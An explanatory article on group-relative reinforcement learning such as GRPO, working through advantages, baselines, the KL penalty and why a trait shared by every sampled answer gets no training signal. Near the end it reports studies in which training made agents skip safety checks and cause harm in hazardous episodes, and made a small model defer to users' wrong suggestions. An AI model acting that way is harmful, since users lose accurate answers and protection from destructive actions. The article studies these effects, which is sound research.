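# Behaviors that group-relative reinforcement learning cannot correct because every sample shares them

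## How group-relative training turns samples into updates

Group-relative reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a language model after its initial training on text. The model answers the same prompt several times, a scoring rule grades each answer, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely and the worse-than-average ones less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the best known. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as common in the training of reasoning models and fits ten of them into one general formula.

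Group-relative training compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. If all of those answers share a habit, it cannot explain why one scored higher than another, so training has no direct way to select against it. Some of the habits developers most want to remove may be shared in this way, so it matters exactly what the program compares and what else enters the update.

### Policies, rollouts and verifiable rewards

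A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and researchers call this assignment the model's policy. The sampling program picks tokens at random according to the policy, so the same prompt usually yields a different answer on each run. A rollout is one complete answer sampled during training, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. Training raises or lowers the probability of a rollout, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

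The direction of the update depends on the reward, a number attached to the rollout. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach, the reward comes from a second neural network trained on human judgments about which of two answers is better. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for this stage of training, replaced that network with a rule a computer can check, such as a match with the known answer to a math problem, and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A correct answer received a fixed positive reward, and anything else received zero. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) distinguishes the learned judge used in preference tuning from the program used in RLVR, such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

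A checker that compares only final answers is hard to sway with flattery, but it gives the same score to a clear derivation and a muddled one if both end in the right number.

GRPO and verifiable rewards have separate origins. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and used it with a learned reward model. Later that year, the Tulu 3 team trained on verifiable rewards with an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). GRPO is now routinely used with verifiable rewards, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls it the workhorse of training on verifiable reasoning tasks.

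### Why labs train on groups

A reward of 1 carries more information on a prompt the model almost always fails than on one where nearly every rollout earns 1. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO and PPO account for this by subtracting a baseline, a reference score for the prompt, from each rollout's reward to get its advantage.

Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the particular answer leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so no update can make all of them more likely, and the effects of adding a constant to every reward cancel on average. The baseline does reduce the variance of the updates. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this variance is higher when rewards are sparse, with many scores at 0 or 1. Most verifiable rewards fit this description.

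PPO gets its baseline from a value function, a separate network that predicts, from each point in an answer, the reward still to come. *DeepSeekMath* drops this network for two reasons. It is typically about as large as the model in training, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to predict accurately at every token while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) note in *Back to Basics* that PPO keeps up to four models loaded at once: the one in training, a reference copy, the value network and the reward model.

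GRPO replaces the value network with the mean reward of several answers to the same prompt, which estimates how well the model does on that prompt. This requires extra sampling. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, observe that stable training often needs a fairly large group, and give 16 rollouts as an example. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Eight is a common choice in 2026, and both *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) train with it.

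### One group of eight, worked through

For rollout i with reward r_i, in a group of G rollouts, GRPO computes

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. Suppose a model answers a math problem eight times and two answers are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s.

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1 with k correct out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8, or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, and here 2 × 1.73 ≈ 6 × 0.58.

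For each rollout, the program then computes the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, which is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that exact text more likely. It multiplies each gradient by the rollout's advantage, averages the results over the group, and moves the parameters in the resulting direction. This makes the model a little more likely to write things like the two correct answers, which have positive advantages, and a little less likely to write things like the six wrong ones, which have negative advantages.

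Bay and Yearick simplify the sum for right-or-wrong rewards. The update from one prompt equals the average direction of the correct rollouts minus the average direction of the wrong ones, with that difference multiplied by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.433 in the example. It peaks at 0.5 when the group splits four against four, and it is zero when all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail. A group whose rollouts all receive the same reward is called a zero-variance group, and it contributes nothing to this part of the update.

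*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, and shows that when the reward comes only at the end, every token in a rollout receives the same credit. In a correct proof, the decisive step and the filler before it both receive an advantage of +1.73. GRPO ranks whole rollouts against each other, so it cannot identify which part of a rollout earned its rank.

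GRPO is nominally on-policy, meaning that it trains on samples from the model it is updating. In practice, programs often take several update steps on one batch of rollouts, and the model has already changed after the first step. GRPO handles this with clipping, a technique from PPO. It tracks the ratio between a token's new and old probability, and once that ratio has moved past a set limit, often 20 percent, in the direction the advantage favors, the token stops contributing to the update. Clipping limits the size of a change but not its direction, which still comes from the advantage.

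### Other ways to set the baseline

Several methods related to GRPO mainly change the baseline or the scaling. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to preference training, compares each rollout with the mean reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the full group mean and also skips the division. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, keeps GRPO's advantage formula but discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and samples more prompts to replace them. PPO uses a learned value function to predict a baseline at each token, so it does not compare rollouts from the same prompt with one another.

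| Method | Baseline | Divides by group std | Correct rollout | Wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Mean of all 8 | Yes | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| DAPO | Mean of all 8 | Yes | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| RLOO | Mean of the other 7 | No | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| Dr. GRPO | Mean of all 8 | No | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| PPO | Learned prediction | No | Varies by token | Varies by token |

DAPO scores answers 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the values in its row are the same either way because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The RLOO and Dr. GRPO rows differ only by a factor of 8/7, which changing the learning rate can offset.

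Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues object that the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. When one answer in eight is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.00 for each correct answer in an evenly split group. Without the division, the advantages are 0.88 and 0.50. Lambert notes a drawback of removing it, which is that a rare success on a hard problem may be the sample from which the model has most to learn. Neither option is clearly better, and the right choice probably depends on the training set.

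Liu and colleagues also remove the division by answer length. Dividing by length gives short correct answers a larger update per token and long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token, so the formula itself tends to make wrong answers longer over training.

### The KL penalty

Many of these methods add a KL penalty, which does not depend on the ranking. It discourages the model from moving far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's strength, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

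RLHF uses the penalty because a learned reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because a model that optimizes the reward without it loses coherence. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based checker removes this concern, and dropping the penalty also saves the memory the reference model would occupy. *DAPO* instead omits the penalty because a model learning to produce long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

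Use of the KL penalty varies in 2026. *Dataset Mismatch Matters* and *Inverse Reasoning Models* train without one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) keeps it, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) sets β to 0.1, well above the original value.

The argument for dropping the KL penalty holds for the final answer, because a rule that compares final answers stays accurate however far the model drifts. But the rule doesn't constrain the rest of the text, and the KL penalty does. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, outside the advantage, so it applies to every rollout regardless of rank. The penalty measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, not whether it has improved, so it favors keeping any bad habits the reference model already has.

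### Traits, and three things that are easy to confuse

A trait is any recognizable property of a rollout, such as a refusal, a bulleted format, an unsupported claim, or a correct final answer. Its prevalence, p, is the probability that a rollout for a given prompt shows it. A trait is shared when all or nearly all rollouts in a group show it, and the group is mixed when some do and others don't. These terms describe the text of the rollouts, not their rewards, so the worked group above (two 1s and six 0s) can have substantial variance in reward and still share many traits.

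In ordinary training runs, what the reward measures differs from what varies between rollouts, and both differ from what the developer cares about. Discussions of what reinforcement learning "teaches" a model often treat the three as the same.

The reward in *Inverse Reasoning Models* is correctness plus a bonus of 0.1 for putting the answer in the required format. Once all eight rollouts in the worked example use that format, the scores become 1.1 and 0.1 and the mean rises to 0.35, but every advantage is unchanged. The bonus therefore no longer affects that group, even though it is still in the reward function.

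Length, by contrast, usually varies within a group. A plain correctness check does not measure length, but if the two correct answers happen to be the short ones, the update still favors their shortness along with everything else in them.

Rollouts can also receive the same score despite differing in ways the developer cares about. *Small Search Agents* notes that when a reward function gives most of a group the same score, the advantages shrink toward zero, however many of those rollouts were wrong. For example, a pass-or-fail rule scores eight failed searches 0 even if one was a sensible near miss and the other seven were wild guesses.

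Suppose a model states every answer with full confidence. On a hard math problem, it writes eight derivations, each ending with a claim that the result is certain, and two of the results are right. The checker compares the final numbers. The correct rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and these advantages apply to every token, including those in the closing claim. The developer would much prefer a model that expresses doubt on a problem it gets wrong three times in four, but no rollout in the group does so, and the reward would have been no higher if one had.

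## Why a trait in every sample gets no signal

In the example of the eight confident derivations, the two correct rollouts contribute a total advantage of +3.46 to the claim of certainty and the six wrong ones contribute −3.46, so the two cancel. The same would happen with any other split, because the advantages in a group sum to zero and a trait that appears in every rollout receives all of them.

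### The push on a trait is a covariance

Let F_i be 1 if rollout i shows the trait and 0 if it does not. A simple measure of the push on the trait is the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that show it:

push = A_1 F_1 + A_2 F_2 + … + A_G F_G

Because the advantages average zero, this sum equals G times the covariance between advantage and trait. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. If every rollout shows the trait, or none does, F always equals its mean, so the covariance is zero whatever the rewards were.

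For right-or-wrong rewards, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derive a version that is easier to read. Suppose k of the G rollouts are correct, and the trait appears in a of the correct ones and b of the wrong ones. Each correct rollout has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one −√(k/(G − k)). Adding these up over the rollouts with the trait gives

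push = √(k(G − k)) × (a/k − b/(G − k))

The square root is positive whenever the group contains both right and wrong answers, so the direction depends on the bracket, which is the trait's frequency among the successes minus its frequency among the failures. (Bay and Yearick's formula for the whole update also subtracts wrong rollouts from correct ones.) The claim of certainty appears in both successes and all six failures, so its bracket is 2/2 − 6/6 = 0.

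Now suppose the model expresses doubt in one of the two correct answers and five of the six wrong ones. The push on doubt is 3.46 × (1/2 − 5/6) ≈ −1.15. Training makes doubt less likely, even though it was mostly appropriate, because the reward measures only correctness and doubt was more common in the wrong answers. So variation within the group gives a trait a signal, but that signal may not be what the developer wants.

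Abdulsalam and colleagues derived the formula to explain an experiment. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters under a known grammar, then rewarded it for reaching a target letter. The reward did not require the intermediate rewrites to be valid, but a program could check each one afterwards. GRPO kept invalid rewrites rare. Rejection fine-tuning, which discards failed answers and trains the model to imitate the successful ones, accumulated many more. One explanation, based on the formula, is that GRPO makes an invalid rewrite less likely when it is more common in failures than in successes, while rejection fine-tuning copies it from any success that contains it. This is decent evidence that the contrast works on traits that vary. An invalid rewrite present in all of a prompt's rollouts would have had a contrast of zero.

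The formula gives a direction but leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and token-level constants. It also counts every rollout equally. Where a method weights rollouts unevenly, for example by length, Fontana and colleagues find a bias even on opening tokens that all rollouts share. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which equates the actual change in a trait's average level with a different covariance.

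Whether a trait counts as shared also depends on how precisely one describes it. Eight answers that are all too long share the trait "over 500 words", but their lengths may range from 600 to 1,400 words. The covariance works for numbers as well as for yes-or-no traits, so a reward that falls with each extra word can still favor the shorter answers. If every answer ends with the same fixed sentence, there is no such variation, and the update gets no signal about that habit.

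### A penalty that changes no advantage

Suppose the developer tries to correct overconfidence by adding a detector that recognizes claims of certainty perfectly, and subtracting 0.5 from the reward of every rollout that makes one. All eight rollouts in the example make such a claim, so each loses 0.5.

| | Two correct rollouts | Six wrong rollouts | Group mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
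| Reward without penalty | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 |
| Reward with penalty | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.433 |
| Advantage in both cases | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty cancels out of every advantage, as the format bonus did once all eight rollouts earned it. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, proves more generally that adding any constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. A penalty of 50 would have no more effect than a penalty of 0.5. The developer would see the average reward drop on the training charts and might reasonably conclude that the penalty was working.

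This changes if one of the six wrong rollouts admits doubt and so escapes the penalty. Its reward is 0, while the other wrong answers stay at −0.5 and the correct ones at 0.5. The advantages are now about +1.60 for each correct answer, −0.73 for each confident wrong answer and +0.44 for the doubtful one. The update now makes the doubtful answer more likely, even though it is still wrong. The penalty is the same in both groups, and the only difference is that the model wrote one answer without the trait.

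### The group mean is not the cause

Subtracting the group mean removed the penalty, so a different baseline might seem to fix the problem. We can test this by removing the baseline entirely and checking whether a signal appears.

Policy-gradient methods multiply each reward by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. This gradient is called the score function and written ∇ log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. The average of the score function over the model's own samples is

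Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one whatever the parameters are. Multiplying the average by a number b that depends on the prompt but not on the answer still gives zero, so subtracting b as a baseline doesn't change the expected update. A penalty that is the same for every possible answer to a prompt is also such a number, so it vanishes from the expected update even when no baseline is subtracted.

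The result also holds for baselines that are not constant. Mishra and colleagues prove it token by token for baselines that depend on the text written so far, including PPO's value function. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) allows random baselines too, provided that, given the prompt, they are independent of the answer.

GRPO's group mean does not quite meet this condition, because it includes the rollout's own reward. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, proves that this only multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 in a group of eight. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) derives the factor by expanding the baseline term. The products of the other rollouts' rewards with the rollout's score function average to zero, which leaves only the rollout's own reward, weighted by 1/G.

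Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to justify, since Sakib's proof does not cover it. The standard deviation depends on all the rewards, including the rollout's own, so the division can change what training optimizes. But it cannot create a signal for a shared trait, because the advantages already sum to zero and dividing them all by the same number keeps the sum at zero.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, find that the group mean is a biased estimate of the model's true success rate in groups that contain both successes and failures, the only groups that produce an update. On a problem the model solves 5 percent of the time, such groups of eight have an average reward of about 0.15, so the baseline is too high and the advantages are too low. This may well affect how much a model learns from hard problems. But using the true success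 rate as the baseline would still give the claim of certainty no signal on average. The claim would be reinforced in groups that did better than that rate and discouraged in groups that did worse, and over many groups the two effects would cancel.

Subtracting the group mean does reduce noise. Without a baseline, the 0.5 penalty pushes the model away from whichever eight answers it sampled. Those pushes don't cancel exactly in a single batch, so the parameters move, but the movement is random with respect to the trait because every answer in the batch has it. With the group mean subtracted, the penalty cancels exactly in every batch.

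If a trait depends on a single token that the model writes with probability 1, the log probability of that token is 0. This is the highest value it can take, so its gradient is zero. Multiplying that gradient by an advantage of any size still gives zero.

A shared trait gets no signal because all of the samples come from the model in training, and that model shows the trait every time. Rejection fine-tuning uses neither a baseline nor any comparison with failures, but Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with many samples and small steps, its update points in the same direction as the ordinary policy gradient. A developer who imitated successes instead of comparing samples within a group would therefore, on average, still put no pressure on the shared trait.

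The proof covers only expected updates, and the algorithms used in practice have parts it leaves out. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested several of these algorithms with random rewards, for which the expected policy gradient is also zero. Models trained with RLOO stayed roughly the same, as the theory predicts, but models trained with PPO and GRPO changed.

### Three situations that give the same zero

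If training has not changed a trait, the developer needs to know why, because the covariance can be zero for different reasons that require different fixes.

The simplest possibility is that the reward does not measure the trait, as when a checker compares only final numbers. *One Offset, Two Directions* (2026) explains that under a group-mean baseline, rollouts with equal rewards get equal advantages however much they differ. Sampling more varied answers would not fix this. If some of them expressed doubt, training would encourage or discourage doubt depending on whether it happened to accompany correct answers, as in the calculation that gave −1.15.

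The reward may instead measure the trait accurately while every rollout shows it, as with the 0.5 penalty. More variation among rollouts would then be enough, and better measurement would not help. A less obvious version arises when a bonus depends on correctness. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers methods that reward a model for relying on the order of events in a video, by adding a bonus C to correct answers when the model does worse on a scrambled version. If every correct rollout in a group earns the same bonus, the rewards become 1 + C and 0 instead of 1 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 1 + C, so the advantages are the same as those from a plain correctness check. The bonus varies within the group, but only with correctness, so it adds no information.

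In a third case, the trait varies from one prompt to another but not among the answers to any one prompt. Suppose a model always uses bulleted lists on easy problems and never on hard ones, and gets seven of eight answers right on an easy problem and one of eight on a hard one. The push toward bullets is the share of correct answers that have them minus the share of incorrect answers that have them, which is zero on both the easy problem (7/7 − 1/1) and the hard one (0/1 − 0/7). This is easy to miss in a training log because, across all sixteen answers, 88 percent of those with bullets are correct against 12 percent of those without, which suggests that training would favor bullets.

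The covariance over a whole batch is the average covariance within prompts plus the covariance between the prompts' averages. Only the within-prompt part enters the expected update. A batch-wide baseline would not add the between-prompt part, since by the proof above any baseline that does not depend on the answer gives the same expected update. The update should exclude the between-prompt part, because the model does not choose its prompts and the easy problem's higher average reward did not come from the bullets.

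A measure's correlation with success can differ between pooled data and individual problems. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 measures predicted how often a partial solution led to a right answer, using 600 partial solutions to 22 math problems. Similarity to the reference solution had a correlation of +0.10 with success over the pooled data, but −0.01 within problems. The model's average uncertainty while writing had a stronger correlation within problems (−0.23) than over the pooled data (−0.14). These correlations are weak and come from a small set of problems, and the measures are not traits a developer would worry about. Still, a pooled correlation can evidently suggest training pressure where there is almost none, or understate it.

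*Policy-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Spatial Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) identifies one source of such gaps. When every answer in a group is wrong, or every answer is right, a feature cannot covary with the outcome, even if it varies between rollouts. Pooling these groups with the rest dilutes the association between the feature and the outcome, by an amount that depends on how many of them the batch contains.

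### Groups in which every reward is equal

A trait that every sample shares gets no signal from the reward, even when the rewards differ widely. This is easy to confuse with a zero-variance group, where the rewards are all equal and so no trait gets a signal. Zero-variance groups have received far more attention than shared traits.

| | Rewards differ | Rewards all equal |
|---|---|---|
| Some rollouts show the trait | A signal, if trait and reward covary | No signal for any trait |
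| Every rollout shows the trait | A signal for other traits, none for this one | No signal for any trait |

Rollouts in a zero-variance group can still differ from one another. *TRCA* (2026) notes this for long agent tasks in which every attempt fails. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) also points out that a zero advantage doesn't always mean a zero gradient, because the KL penalty, if the developer uses one, still applies.

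Groups with identical rewards are common. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with eight rollouts per prompt and recorded how often the rewards in a group differed. On math problems, rewards differed in 45.8 percent of groups for the smaller model and 53.4 percent for the larger one. On logic puzzles, they differed in 37.2 and 42.8 percent. More than half of the groups therefore gave no signal in three of the four runs, which explains why so many methods try to filter out or replace such groups.

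None of that filtering helps with a shared trait. *DAPO*'s resampling would keep the group of eight confident derivations because two are right and six are wrong, but the group gives no net signal on confidence because all eight share it. Even if every group had both right and wrong answers, the model could still never express doubt.

Grading mistakes can also make rewards unequal. Sakib calculates that if a grader has an independent 10 percent chance of failing each correct answer, a group of eight correct answers will get unequal rewards 57 percent of the time. These groups would appear in the charts as informative, although their reward differences come only from random grading errors.

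### When almost every sample shows the trait

A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so the prevalence p of a trait is rarely exactly 1. It is more likely to be 0.99 or 0.999, and the few samples without the trait provide some training signal, the amount of which depends on p.

Suppose again that the trait hangs on one choice, which the model makes with probability p, and that p depends on a single parameter, the log-odds of the choice. The score function for this parameter is 1 − p when a rollout shows the trait and −p when it does not. Let R₁ be the average reward of rollouts with the trait and R₀ the average reward of those without. The expected push is

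p × (1 − p) × R₁ + (1 − p) × (−p) × R₀ = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

So the signal is the difference in reward multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the share of rollouts that show the trait. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.0099 when p is 0.99, and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. The same difference in reward therefore produces a signal about 25 times weaker at 0.99 than at an even split, and 250 times weaker at 0.999. The prevalence changes even more slowly than the signal suggests, because a shift in the log-odds barely changes a probability that is already close to 1. A real model has billions of parameters, and no single one controls the trait, so these figures show how the signal scales but don't predict the course of a training run.

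An expected push of 0.001 does not mean a tiny push in every group. Most groups contain no exception and give no signal about the trait at all, and now and then one group does. The chance that a group of G independent rollouts is mixed is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

since p^G is the chance that all of them show the trait and (1 − p)^G the chance that none does. Researchers usually apply this formula to right and wrong answers. *PATS* (2026) uses it to argue for tasks of middling difficulty, and *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) to predict how many groups will survive filtering. Nothing in it is specific to rewards, and it works equally well for traits.

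| Prevalence p | p(1 − p) | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 16 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.2% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

The chance of a mixed group stays high over a wide range of p and drops steeply near 0 and 1. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) calculates that with eight rollouts, at least half of the groups are mixed for any p between about 0.08 and 0.92. Most problems of ordinary difficulty fall inside that range, but a habit that a model acquired in earlier training and shows almost every time falls outside it.

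At a prevalence of 0.99, increasing the group size from 8 rollouts to 64 raises the chance that a group contains at least one exception from 7.7 to 47 percent, but it takes eight times as many rollouts. Eight separate groups of eight would contain at least one exception just as often, because the number of exceptions depends on how many rollouts the model writes, not on how the program groups them. The larger group does gain slightly from comparing each exception with more neighbors. Ellison and colleagues give the expected sum of squared deviations in a group as (G − 1)p(1 − p), which comes to 63p(1 − p) for one group of 64 and 56p(1 − p) for eight groups of eight, a difference of about 12 percent.

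Sampling settings can remove even the rare exceptions. In their grammar experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues drew each token from the five most probable ones, a common kind of restriction. If the model can avoid a habit only by choosing the sixth most probable token, the habit has a prevalence of exactly 1 in training, whatever probability the model assigns to the alternative.

A mixed group is necessary for a signal but doesn't guarantee one. If the rollout that differs earns the same reward as the others, the covariance between the trait and the reward is still zero.

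### What dividing by the standard deviation does to a rare exception

GRPO's division by the standard deviation counteracts this fading in groups that contain an exception. If seven of eight correct answers lose 0.5 for claiming certainty and the eighth earns the full reward, the eighth gets an advantage of √7, or about +2.65, and the others get −0.38 each. A lone correct answer among seven wrong ones gets the same +2.65. Without the division, the exception would get only +0.44.

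The size of the penalty doesn't change the GRPO advantages. If the seven had lost 0.001 instead of 0.5, the exception would still get +2.65, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the penalty. Without division by the standard deviation, its advantage would be 0.0009. *ViRA* proves the opposite case, in which one rollout in a group of N scores slightly lower than the others and gets −√(N − 1), however small the gap. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that no advantage can exceed √(N − 1) in size, which is 2.65 for a group of eight and 7.94 for a group of 64.

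Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, describes the same effect in terms of the model's success rate. If a fraction s of rollouts earns the reward, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − s)/s), which grows without bound as s approaches zero. In a very large group whose rewards differ only because of a trait with prevalence p, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the scale of the signal from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)). At a prevalence of 0.99, this raises it from 0.0099 to 0.0995, about a tenfold gain.

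Dividing by the standard deviation makes each exception in a group of eight count for more, but it does not make exceptions more frequent. At a prevalence of 0.999, about one group in 125 contains an exception, and the other 124 give no signal about the trait with or without the division. The division also amplifies grading errors. In Sakib's example, a faulty grader wrongly fails one correct answer in a group of eight, and that answer gets an advantage of −2.47. (The magnitude is slightly below 2.65 because Sakib uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1.) If that answer is also the exception to a habit, training discourages the exception almost as strongly as it can.

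The limit on advantages also means that a developer cannot compensate for rarity with a harsher penalty. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this for agents that carry out harmless-looking requests in which a hidden hazard occasionally makes direct action destructive. A careful agent checks first, which slightly lowers its reward. GRPO made the agents less careful. On one benchmark, an agent based on Qwen3-8B caused harm in 91.6 percent of hazardous episodes before GRPO and 99.7 percent after. Multiplying the negative rewards by 4 or 8 helped little, and most hazardous episodes still ended in a violation.

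Part of the explanation is that acting directly earned more reward on average than checking, so the reward favored the wrong habit. The harsher penalty also did almost nothing to correct this, because each rollout was scored relative to its group. When one rollout caused harm, its advantage was already close to the limit, so a larger penalty could barely change it. In groups where no rollout caused harm, the penalty did not apply, and checking slightly lowered a rollout's reward relative to the others. If every rollout in a group acted directly and caused the same harm, the penalty would cancel out, whatever its size.

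## How a shared trait can still spread, fade or become fixed

A trait that gets no signal from the reward can still change during training. For the claim of certainty, we showed that the advantages in one group sum to zero. But a training step changes parameters that affect every answer to every prompt, and it includes weights, limits and penalties that this sum leaves out.

### The Price equation and hitchhiking

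Soubki and colleagues give an exact expression for the change. Let s be a score for how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If T is the trait's average level over the model's answers, then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

This is the Price equation. Its first term, selection, is positive when the answers that show the trait become more probable. The second term, transmission, covers changes in a given answer's trait score. Transmission is zero for any trait that a reader can identify from the text, such as refusal, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for traits defined by the model's internal activity, because the same text may produce different activity after an update.

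Selection here depends on how the trait covaries with ω, which reflects everything the step did, and not just with the advantage. But if every answer the model could write shows the trait, s never varies and selection is still zero. Eight samples that all show the trait don't establish this, because the model may have exceptions that it writes rarely or on other prompts, and their probabilities can change.

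Soubki and colleagues use the term hitchhiking for a trait that changes this way without being a target of the reward. They first demonstrate it in a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, all equally likely at the start. Each answer has a hidden quality, which sets its chance of earning the reward, and a fixed yes-or-no trait, which is not used to compute the reward. They vary the trait's initial prevalence and its correlation with quality, then run GRPO for 2,000 updates without clipping or a KL penalty. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward was the same in every run.

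At a prevalence of 0.99, however, all 16 answers would have the trait on about 85 percent of prompts, so training on those prompts could not change it.

The first language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, which was correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight answers per question. Deference was measured by asking the model 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions in turn, and checking whether its answer changed to match the suggestion.

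When suggestions were right 75 or 90 percent of the time, two of three runs ended up following almost every wrong one. At 50 percent, one of three did. The effect stayed near zero at 10 and 25 percent and in a control without suggestions. This makes sense, since a suggestion that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than a guess among four options. The control runs learned the arithmetic and answered 99 percent of the questions correctly when no suggestion was shown, so a model could also earn reward by solving the problems itself.

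A second experiment tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base over 20 updates on math word problems. All the trained layers came after the layer where the features were measured, so transmission was zero by construction. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally rose, and those that correlated with wrong answers generally fell. Most of the change had happened by the fifth update. The predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

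That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the Price equation is an identity and estimating ω requires the updated model. The equation therefore accounts for a change after the fact and does not forecast it. The more important finding is that a correctness-only reward, with no grading errors, could produce near-total deference. However, all of these traits varied at the start, so the experiments show how a trait can become universal but don't show how a universal one can fade.

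### The commoner of two equally good behaviors

The deference runs also differed from one another under identical settings. A toy model published in 2026 by Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the outcome, suggests why. The model chooses among a few behaviors, and each behavior has its own adjustable score, called a logit, that sets its probability through the softmax function. In the expected policy-gradient update, the logit of behavior i changes in proportion to

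π_i × (r_i − r̄)

where π_i is the behavior's probability, r_i its reward and r̄ the average reward. Two behaviors with equal rewards have the same value in the bracket, but the commoner one has the larger π_i and so gets the larger increase.

Suppose a model solves a problem one way 30 percent of the time and another way 10 percent of the time, and fails otherwise. Both solutions earn 1 and failure earns 0. Working the equations through gives these figures:

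| Success rate | Commoner solution | Rarer solution | Ratio | Groups of eight containing the rarer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 | 57% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 | 57% |
| 99% | 95% | 4.0% | 24 to 1 | 28% |
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74 to 1 | 10% |

The rarer solution keeps its share while there are still many failures to displace, and then its share shrinks. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) gives the first proof that the ratio between two such behaviors keeps rising as long as some other behavior earns less. If every behavior earned the same, the bracketed term would be zero and the shares would not change.

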